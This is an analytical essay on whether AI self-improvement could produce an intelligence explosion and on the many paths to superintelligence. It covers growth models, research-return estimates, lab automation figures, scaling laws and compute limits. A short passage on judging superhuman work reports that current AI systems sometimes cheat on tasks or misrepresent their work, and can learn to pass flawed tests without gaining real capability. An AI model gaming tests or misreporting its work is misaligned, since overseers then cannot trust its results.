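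Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. But research at ten times the present speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. Eth and Davidson also expect people to move to whatever tasks AI can't do. Once AI did 95 percent of the work, human researchers could all work on the last 5 percent, which would then get 20 times as much human effort as before.

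His fourth reason is physical constraints. Chip makers already struggle with heat, the cost of factories, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These problems could slow the growth of computing power long before Landauer's limit does, though better software can improve AI on existing chips.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts, as most people would, that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But as with Elo ratings, the size of the gain depends on the scale used to measure it. Many models of self-improvement avoid this problem by measuring how much research AI can do on given hardware.

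### Three kinds of growth

A common model of self-improvement is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's ability, k sets the initial pace and r describes how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1), and there are three cases:

- If r = 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.
- If r is less than 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last.
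- If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Even when r is less than 1, this equation puts no ceiling on A. With r = 1/2, for example, A eventually grows with the square of time and passes every level if the research continues. Diminishing returns of this kind determine how long it takes and how much it costs to reach a given level.

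Ord shows how r follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is larger when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C, and let A be the efficiency of its software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

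dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one, and doubling its efficiency takes two papers. The table compares two cases, in which each doubling takes either 3 or 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

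| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers (tripling) | Months | Papers (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The researchers in this example never duplicate work, so λ = 1. The number of papers needed grows by a factor of 2^β with each doubling. If that number triples each time, β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.42, so progress slows. If it grows by half, ideas still get harder to find, but β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.42, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

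AI progress can be dramatic even if it fizzles out. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, AI software first doubles in a month, and each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. The software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

### Growth that speeds up and then levels off

Hardly anyone expects AI to become infinitely capable, so the equation must fail at some point. Adding the levelling-off term from Ord's simpler model gives

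dA/dt = kA^r − kA^(r+1)/K

where K is again the ceiling. The growth rate is now kA^(r−1)(1 − A/K), so growth far below the ceiling still looks almost the same whatever K is. With r = 1.42, the growth rate keeps rising until A is about 30 percent of K. Acceleration is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is very high.

### The time per cycle

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but designing and training a new AI system takes time. Ord proved in August 2026 that this delay makes runaway growth, in which ability passes every finite level before some fixed date, much harder. Such growth requires infinitely many improvement cycles before that date, so the time per cycle must shrink towards zero.

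The time each cycle takes must also shrink quickly enough. If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they take two years in total, and adding the same amount of ability each time is enough for runaway growth. But if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit, and growth never runs away, however much each cycle adds.

Ord thinks cycles can't become arbitrarily short. Developing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades, and improving pretraining can take months. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same. If cycles have a minimum length and each one multiplies ability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes a fast exponential before it levels off.

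That could easily be fast enough for superintelligence. An AI system that doubled its efficiency every three months would improve sixteenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in two and a half years. Ord points out that doing today's research ten times faster would be dangerous even if the shape of the curve didn't change. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out runaway growth without strong assumptions about the formula, because the outcome depends on how the process behaves later.

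### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers have tried to use past progress to estimate whether returns are high enough for acceleration. They usually report the ratio λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. This ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's exponent is, although the two numbers usually differ.

Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates of this ratio. The central figure for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, and for programs that solve a type of logic problem it is 3.5. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high after AI took over all the research,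 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

But these figures come from years when computing power was also growing fast, which may have made researchers look more productive than they were. Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to correct for this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start with 1.4 and raise it to about 4, because better software also makes models more capable and because developers keep improving models after pretraining. They then lower it to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and for ideas becoming harder to find by 2030. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6. At their median values, each doubling would take only about 3 percent less time than the last, so a small error in any of these adjustments could mean that progress slows instead of accelerating.

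### How far software could improve

A software explosion would end when programs approached the best possible use of the hardware. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for that limit to lie just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. They expect developers to train such an AI with far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient training is possible.

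Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16. They assume an AI trained with 10^28 operations. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second, the figure Carlsmith favoured, performs about 10^24 in 30 years. The AI would therefore need about 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn its job. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the ratio between 100 and a million.

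They then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. A brain has far more connections than it has experiences to learn from, and they guess that fixing this mismatch could improve learning by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Multiplied together with several smaller gains, these give a total of between 10^4 and 10^14. They reduce the upper figure to 10^10 in case they have counted some gains twice.

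The total equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about a tenfold increase in effective compute a year. Davidson and Houlden call this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty. A reader of the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that the model looks more rigorous than its evidence justifies. The objection is fair, especially for the upper end of the estimate, because the largest past gain Davidson and Houlden mention is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model.

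In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to AI research fall steadily and reach zero at the limit. If they start at 1.2, they drop below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress stops accelerating long before software stops improving. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

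### What AI companies have measured

AI already does a substantial part of this research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. If that 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

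Chan and colleagues quote statements from OpenAI and Google, which also report using AI in nearly all work of this kind. But wide use doesn't show how much faster research has become. If AI research is getting harder, AI's help might only be keeping progress steady, much as the growing number of chip researchers kept Moore's law going. Current systems also have clear gaps. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

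Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably getting close. The threshold is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which they cite on this point, leaves it to future work to estimate when acceleration would sustain itself in a model with economic feedback loops.

### Experiments and training time

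Software research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but their median estimate is that software would improve only eight times as fast, because the AI systems would share the same computers.

Whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion could depend on how large the necessary experiments are. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that it can't if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, but an idea that works at a small scale sometimes fails at a large one. Nobody yet knows how much the need for large experiments could shrink if predictions improved.

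Choosing experiments well also saves computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can predict better than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. This is some evidence against the idea that AI can write code but will always need people to decide what to try.

Training also causes delays, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, or keep improving one model instead of training new ones from scratch. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model of AI development, the estimated chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed.

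### Judging superhuman work

Self-improvement also requires a way to recognise improvements. This is often easier in AI research than elsewhere, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new model learns faster. But Chan and colleagues note that AI systems that do better on benchmarks aren't always more useful in practice, and that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. If AI systems doing research work towards a flawed test, their successors may become better at passing it without becoming more capable.

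Ord thinks the lack of good tests could create a plateau. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. He suggests that in fields without such checks, today's methods might stop improving even with unlimited effective compute. AI could then go through an explosion in efficiency and still not surpass people in every field.

People can judge some of this work, but they are slow. If human review takes a tenth as long as the whole research process used to take, and can't speed up, progress can't become more than ten times faster. Reviewers may also fail to understand superhuman work. The proof checker Lean could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without anyone following all of it, but no comparable program can determine whether an unfamiliar research plan will succeed.

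Research may still progress with imperfect judgement, but more slowly. Feng and colleagues found that imperfect filters can still prevent model collapse. People can also measure how well a new chip or training method works without understanding how an AI thought of it. Imperfect judgement is most harmful for work whose value takes years to become clear, such as a long research programme, because waiting for the outcome lengthens each improvement cycle.

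## The argument from many paths

If AI research slows down for any of these reasons, superintelligence might still arrive some other way. Bostrom listed several paths in *Superintelligence* and concluded that their number should make us more confident of getting there eventually. Two guides for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, summarise the chapter. It has five paths:

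- Artificial intelligence
- Whole brain emulation
- Biological enhancement, for example by selecting embryos over many rounds for genes associated with intelligence
- Brain-computer interfaces
- Networks and organisations, in which many connected minds become superintelligent as a group

According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought emulation and biological enhancement would probably succeed after enough gradual progress, while the route to AI was less clear. He considered brain-computer interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence.

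A second path is most valuable if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Bostrom wrote in a 2014 article for The Conversation that brain emulation would need very sophisticated technology to slice, scan and simulate a brain, but no deep new theory. AI doesn't need that scanning technology, though it might need new theory.

### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

Chalmers divides the case for superintelligence into three premises:

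1. There will be AGI before long.
2. If there is AGI, there will soon be a system more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is such a system, there will soon be superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as people not wanting to build such systems or governments preventing it. Chalmers thought the motivational ones were the most likely.

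He gives two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and the simulation would behave intelligently. The evolution argument is that a process with no foresight produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it much faster.

The evolution argument turned out to be the weaker one. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our existence is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers gave the evolution argument a secondary role. He agreed with Shulman and Bostrom that octopuses are some evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, because theirs evolved separately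 from ours, but octopuses are far below the human level.

One sound argument is enough to establish the first premise, but the conclusion depends on all three. If the second and third premises each have an 80 percent chance of being true, given the one before, then the probability of superintelligence is 64 percent even if AGI is certain, and more paths to AGI can't raise it.

### DeepMind's four paths

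Genewein and colleagues start where Chalmers's first premise ends, with AGI already built. They describe four paths from there to superintelligence:

- **Scaling:** Developers keep increasing computing power, model size and data.
- **New paradigms:** Researchers replace today's methods with very different ones, which are almost impossible to predict.
- **Groups of agents:** Many AGI systems form something like a company or a market that can do far more than its members. An AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.
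- **Recursive self-improvement:** AI takes over more and more of AI research.

Researchers can pursue these paths in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. More computing power makes it possible to run more agents, which can do research that might produce a new paradigm. If scaling hit a ceiling, researchers would probably look harder for alternatives.

Scaling and groups of agents are especially linked, because enough fast copies of a human-level system might together be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the central question about scaling may be whether the world can sustain it for long enough.

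### Does it matter which account of AI is right?

Some prominent critics of language models also expect superhuman machines. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that scaling up language models won't produce human-level intelligence, but he has repeatedly said that machines will eventually surpass people. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next.

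Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in 2025 that language models learn to imitate people, not to pursue goals and learn from the results. He considers them a dead end. Supporters of scaling nevertheless often cite his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which observes that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. In the 2025 interview, Sutton also predicted that researchers would figure out how intelligence works and wouldn't stop at the human level.

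Chalmers extends the argument to people who deny that the brain works like an ordinary computer, such as Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought the brain doesn't work by following rules. Even if either is right, the brain could still be a physical mechanism, so engineers might build a machine that works the same way. The table lists several views of intelligence, each with a path that would remain open if that view were true.

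| If this is true | Path that could still work |
|---|---|
| More computation and data are enough | Scaling |
| Language models lack something essential | A new learning method |
| Single minds achieve little, but societies achieve a lot | Groups of agents |
| Nobody can work out the principles of intelligence | Whole brain emulation |
| The brain uses physics that no computer can simulate | A machine that uses the same physics |
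| The mind is partly non-physical | Perhaps none |
| Human ability is near the ceiling for any mind | None |

Chalmers sees little evidence for a non-physical mind that controls behaviour, although he doesn't consider the matter settled. In each of the first five rows a path is open, but it may not be likely to succeed. LeCun and Sutton, for example, could be right about language models but wrong about what would work instead.

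### The arithmetic

Suppose five paths each have a 30 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 percent.

Now suppose that all five depend on a single condition, which has a 50 percent chance of holding. If it holds, each path has a 60 percent chance. Each path still has a 30 percent chance overall, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now

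0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5) = 0.49

The table keeps every path at 30 percent overall and varies only the chance that the shared condition holds.

| Chance that the condition holds | Each path's chance if it holds | At least one of 5 succeeds | At least one of 10 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 95% | 32% | 81% | 93% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 72% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

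If every path depends on the same condition, the probability that at least one succeeds cannexceed the probability that the condition holds, however many paths there are. This limit hardly matters if the condition is almost certain to hold, but it does matter if the condition is doubtful.

Whether the paths are independent also changes what we should learn from failures. If four independent paths fail, the fifth still has a 30 percent chance of success. If all five depend on a condition that has a 50 percent chance of holding, the fifth path's chance drops to about 1.5 percent, because four failures are strong evidence that the condition doesn't hold. Chalmers acknowledged in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, including direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. Machine learning then improved enormously once researchers had far more computing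 power and data, so any barrier common to all the paths wasn't permanent.

Dependence between paths can also raise the total chance of success. If two independent paths each have a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. If researchers who gave up on the first path moved to the second and raised its chance to 45 percent, the total would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45, or 61.5 percent. Genewein and colleagues expect a shift of this kind if scaling stalls.

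### What the paths share

Computing power is the most obvious shared requirement. Groups of agents need more of it as they grow, and an emulated brain would need a powerful computer. New paradigms may need it too. Genewein and colleagues point out that the advantages of a new method might appear only at a large scale. Someone would have to pay for that test, perhaps on hardware and software designed for the old method. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, which makes them mainly in Taiwan with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A war over Taiwan could therefore set back every machine path at once, though it would affect embryo selection much less.

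The paths are also linked by funding. After the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI in 1973, the British government stopped supporting most of the field, not only the methods that had disappointed. Something similar could happen if investors lost faith in language models, and the researchers in the 61.5 percent example would then have no money to move to another path. But even a disappointing AI system can earn money or help with research, and Genewein and colleagues list both effects among the things that might keep progress going.

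If all minds faced a ceiling on intelligence near the human level, no path could lead to superintelligence. Evidence from physics, brains and games gives little reason to expect such a ceiling, so this condition belongs near the top of the table.

A deliberate halt is harder to assess. Genewein and colleagues think accidents, misuse or a public backlash could lead governments to cap AI progress, but that economic and military competition might override that pressure. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States wouldn't try to prevent superhuman AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

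Governments have sometimes kept a technology from being used. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person in the three decades since the birth of Dolly the sheep. But few people wanted human clones, while AI could bring profit and military power. The effect of a halt would also depend on what it restricted. A limit on chips would slow scaling, groups of agents and most self-improvement all at once. It would do less to stop a new algorithm that needed little computing power, and nothing to stop embryo selection.

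### One algorithm or several?

Paths that look different in advance may turn out to rely on the same discovery. In 2010, speech recognition programs modelled sequences of sounds statistically, translation programs used large tables of matching phrases, and computer vision programs looked for features that people had designed by hand. Little more than a decade later, the best systems in all three fields were neural networks, and many used the same basic design, the transformer.

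Games give mixed evidence that many paths lead to superhuman ability. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with fast search and hand-written rules for judging positions, while AlphaZero learned to judge positions through self-play, so chess had at least two paths to superhuman play. In Go, only programs with neural networks have beaten top professionals on equal terms. General intelligence looks more like Go, since nobody has come close to it with hand-written rules.

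The same concern applies to DeepMind's list. If neural networks can't reach superintelligence, larger networks, groups of networks and networks that improve networks could all fail for the same reason. That would leave only a new paradigm, though the networks might be good enough to help find one. Even LeCun's world models are neural networks, and Sutton's field now relies heavily on neural networks too.

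If only one algorithm works and researchers have already found it, superintelligence could be almost certain. But their chances then depend on how good that algorithm is, and the number of apparent paths adds little.

### Paths that stop at the human level

Chalmers's second premise relies on an "extendible method", one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is the standard way to create human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers has the same doubt about emulation. Beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it more faithful to the original mind but no more intelligent.

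Emulation might still help in other ways, since engineers could run the copies faster, link many together, or experiment on them to learn how thinking works. Biological enhancement could also raise human ability, but Chalmers expects the brain's speed and structure to limit the gains as long as the core of the system remains biological.

One reader of *SRG 4* thought organisations were also close to their limit, which left only AI and emulation. The reader concluded, "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent". Another replied that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit. But most of that team's superintelligence would then come from the AI, as a further comment pointed out, so this is hardly a separate path.

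Bostrom thought several of the paths would merge. In The Conversation, he predicted that work on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone had emulated a whole brain. He also expected enhanced people to be better at computer science, and so to bring forward the day when machines overtake us. The biological paths are therefore useful even if they stop well short of superintelligence, but in that case they only make a machine path more likely to succeed and can't replace it if every machine path is closed.

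Chalmers also considers whether human-level intelligence could be a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve. He thinks the number of possible designs makes this less likely. A mind with thousands of adjustable features is stuck only if no small change to them, alone or in combination, improves it. Designers can also jump to a very different design, which evolution can't do. The first point is a smaller version of the argument from many paths and has the same weakness, since one shared limit could make all the changes fail.

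### How many paths are there?

The number of paths depends on how finely someone divides them. Bostrom's article in The Conversation divides them differently from his book, splitting AI into systems inspired by the brain, systems derived from mathematics and systems that rely on brute computing power, then adding emulation and biological enhancement. Three of DeepMind's four paths would count as AI in Bostrom's book, and the fourth, groups of agents, combines two of his paths, AI and networks.

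Splitting a path in two doesn't make success more likely. If AI has a 30 percent chance of success, then splitting it into "AI from text" and "AI from video" and giving each 30 percent would raise the total to 51 percent without any new evidence. It is also doubtful that recursive self-improvement is a separate path, because it is largely a way to speed up the others.

People disagree about which paths belong on the list. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey that asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46 percent chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

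A single path can also depend on several steps. Emulation requires scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scans into a model, and having enough computing power to run it. If each step has a 70 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole path has about a 34 percent chance. Listing paths without these steps can make success look more likely than it is.

A list of paths can also be incomplete. Bostrom's article doesn't include training a network to predict human text, although that method has since produced the most capable general systems. A fair estimate has to leave some probability for paths nobody has thought of yet, even though nobody can say how independent they would be.

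### What "eventually" adds

Bostrom and Chalmers both allow a lot of time. Bostrom's claim that several paths should "get there eventually" has no date and assumes that scientific and technological progress continues. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of AGI before 2100 at somewhat better than even. When critics said the brain might be too complex to emulate, he replied that this century should be enough to simulate individual cells well. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

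Given enough time, even a slow path looks promising. A path with a 1 percent chance of succeeding each year has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within a century and a 95 percent chance within three centuries. But this assumes that the path is possible and that people keep trying. If there is also a 0.2 percent chance each year of a disaster that ends research for good, the chance of ever succeeding levels off at about 83 percent.

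The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that the timing matters. IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. *SRG 4* adds that the rise may be ending.

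A deliberate halt is also a weaker obstacle over a long period. A 30-year ban would prevent superintelligence from arriving within 20 years, but it would only delay its eventual arrival. A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year has an 87 percent chance of collapsing within a century.

The number of paths gives much less support to the claim that superintelligence will arrive within 20 years. Even if parents could select embryos for very high intelligence today, the children would only be starting their careers by then. Nearly all the probability of superintelligence in that time has to come from the machine paths, which depend on the same chips, investors and governments.

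## Evidence on the machine paths

Scaling has the most evidence of any machine path, because developers have measured for years how much a network improves with more computing power. New learning methods have produced a few promising results and some failures. Experiments with groups of agents show large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how a network's errors shrink as the network and its training data grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best known one in 2022, after training more than 400 language models:

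L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures the network's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of adjustable settings in the network, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The terms with N and D shrink towards zero as N and D grow. The irreducible term, 1.69, remains because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can know which name will follow "my sister is called".

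The first row of the table is Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from the same study. Each later row has ten times as many settings and ten times as much text as the row before it, which takes about a hundred times as much computation.

| Settings | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.062 | 1.752 |

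Using a hundred times as much computation roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove. Returns in text prediction therefore diminish steeply, but it's hard to say how much a given drop in loss improves ability. Learning to follow a difficult proof might lower a network's average loss only slightly, because few texts contain such proofs.

The irreducible term is a ceiling for any mind, but only on predicting this kind of text. It is unrelated to the human level. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. The term's estimated value of 1.69 is also uncertain, since a later analysis of Hoffmann's data put it at about 1.82.

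Scaling could lead past the human level if larger models, longer reinforcement learning and more computation per answer keep adding abilities. Genewein and colleagues warn that computation alone is not enough. If thinking is a kind of search, more computation allows more search, but brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and most of the gains come from better ways of searching.

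### Growth in effective compute

DeepMind estimates that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year by multiplying annual growth factors of 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports a similar first factor, 1.49. Its own figure of 2.5 is for the computing power of all the AI chips sold, which already includes the gain in computation per dollar, so spending grows only about 1.7-fold a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, 5-fold a year since 2020, because their cost has risen 3.5-fold a year.

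Software is the most uncertain factor. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, but a reader pointed out that it depends heavily on a few models that used computing power unusually inefficiently.

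| What is growing | Hardware | Software | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's estimate | 3.75 | 3 | 11 |
| All AI chips sold | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Largest training runs | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Largest training runs, with Ho's guess for software | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, which they probably aren't. Ho describes experiments in which switching from an older type of network to the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 in training runs of 10^15 operations, and by a factor of 26 in runs 30 times as large. Some software progress therefore appears only when training runs grow, and software progress would probably slow down if training runs stopped growing.

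Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the rest. This includes distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. In one early example, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities, but somebody has to train the larger model first.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

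Because single tests soon become too easy, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A model with ability C gets this expected score on a test of difficulty D:

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of results. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. The formula has the same form as Elo's, so a steady gain in points means the odds of success on a typical question grow exponentially.

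Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. A rise of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score would have reached only about 167 by then. Part of the difference may be due to a change Epoch AI made to its method that month. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra's September score as 166, and its score under the new method is 169. Even so, the index shows no sign of a slowdown.

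The index also has no mark for the human level, so it can't show how far away superintelligence is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### When data, power, chips and money run short

Text may run short first. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Hoffmann's results imply that developers with a fixed amount of computation should train on about 20 tokens per setting. A model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would then have 15 trillion settings and need about 3 × 10^28 operations to train. That is more than 50 times the computation used to train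 xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, they would reach this size around the start of 2028.

In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run power supplies and chip production could each support by 2030. Power would allow about 2 × 10^29 operations and chip production about 9 × 10^29. Training runs that kept growing fivefold each year would reach those sizes in 2029 and 2030. A later study for DeepMind, which Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* summarises, also found that developers could probably overcome the limits on computing, power and data until 2030.

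| Input | When it may run short | Ways round |
|---|---|---|
| Text | About 2028 | Repeating text, generated text, video, simulations, reinforcement learning |
| Power | About 2029 | New power plants at data centres, training across several sites |
| Chips | About 2030 | More factories, more efficient chips and software |
| Money | About 2029 | Revenue from AI, cheaper training |

The ways around a shortage of training text are the best tested. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on new text. Developers already use reinforcement learning, which needs tasks instead of text, on a large scale.

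Computing power at the largest data centres is already growing more slowly than the computation used in training. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and that the record for computing power at a single site grows about 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. For the computation used in training to grow 5 times a year, runs therefore have to last longer, use a larger share of each site or combine several sites. Combining sites means moving data between them, and Genewein and colleagues note that moving data between chips can already take more time than the calculations.

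The table's figure for money is a simple extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and is quadrupling every year. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly Italy's annual output. Spending on that scale would need enormous revenue, so growth will probably slow before then.

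AI companies could also take a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of global AI computing in 2025. If their computing grew 5 times a year while the world's grew 2.5 times, their share would double each year and reach 100 percent in about two years.

If spending stopped growing, scaling would continue more slowly. On DeepMind's figures, cheaper computation and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. A tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of 11, or longer if software progress also slowed.

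### New ways of learning

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that pretraining, fine-tuning and more computation per answer aren't enough even for AGI. Researchers disagree about what is missing.

| Approach | What its supporters say is missing | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Goals, and feedback from the world | The system learns mainly from the results of its own actions |
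| World models | A grasp of how the physical world responds to actions | The system learns from video and sensors, then plans by predicting outcomes |
| Continual learning | The ability to learn on the job | The system keeps learning after its release |
| Brain-inspired designs | The brain's economy with data and energy | The network or chip copies features of the brain |

Any of these paths could lead beyond human intelligence if it let a machine learn about as efficiently as a person, because the machine could then learn from thousands of lifetimes of experience.

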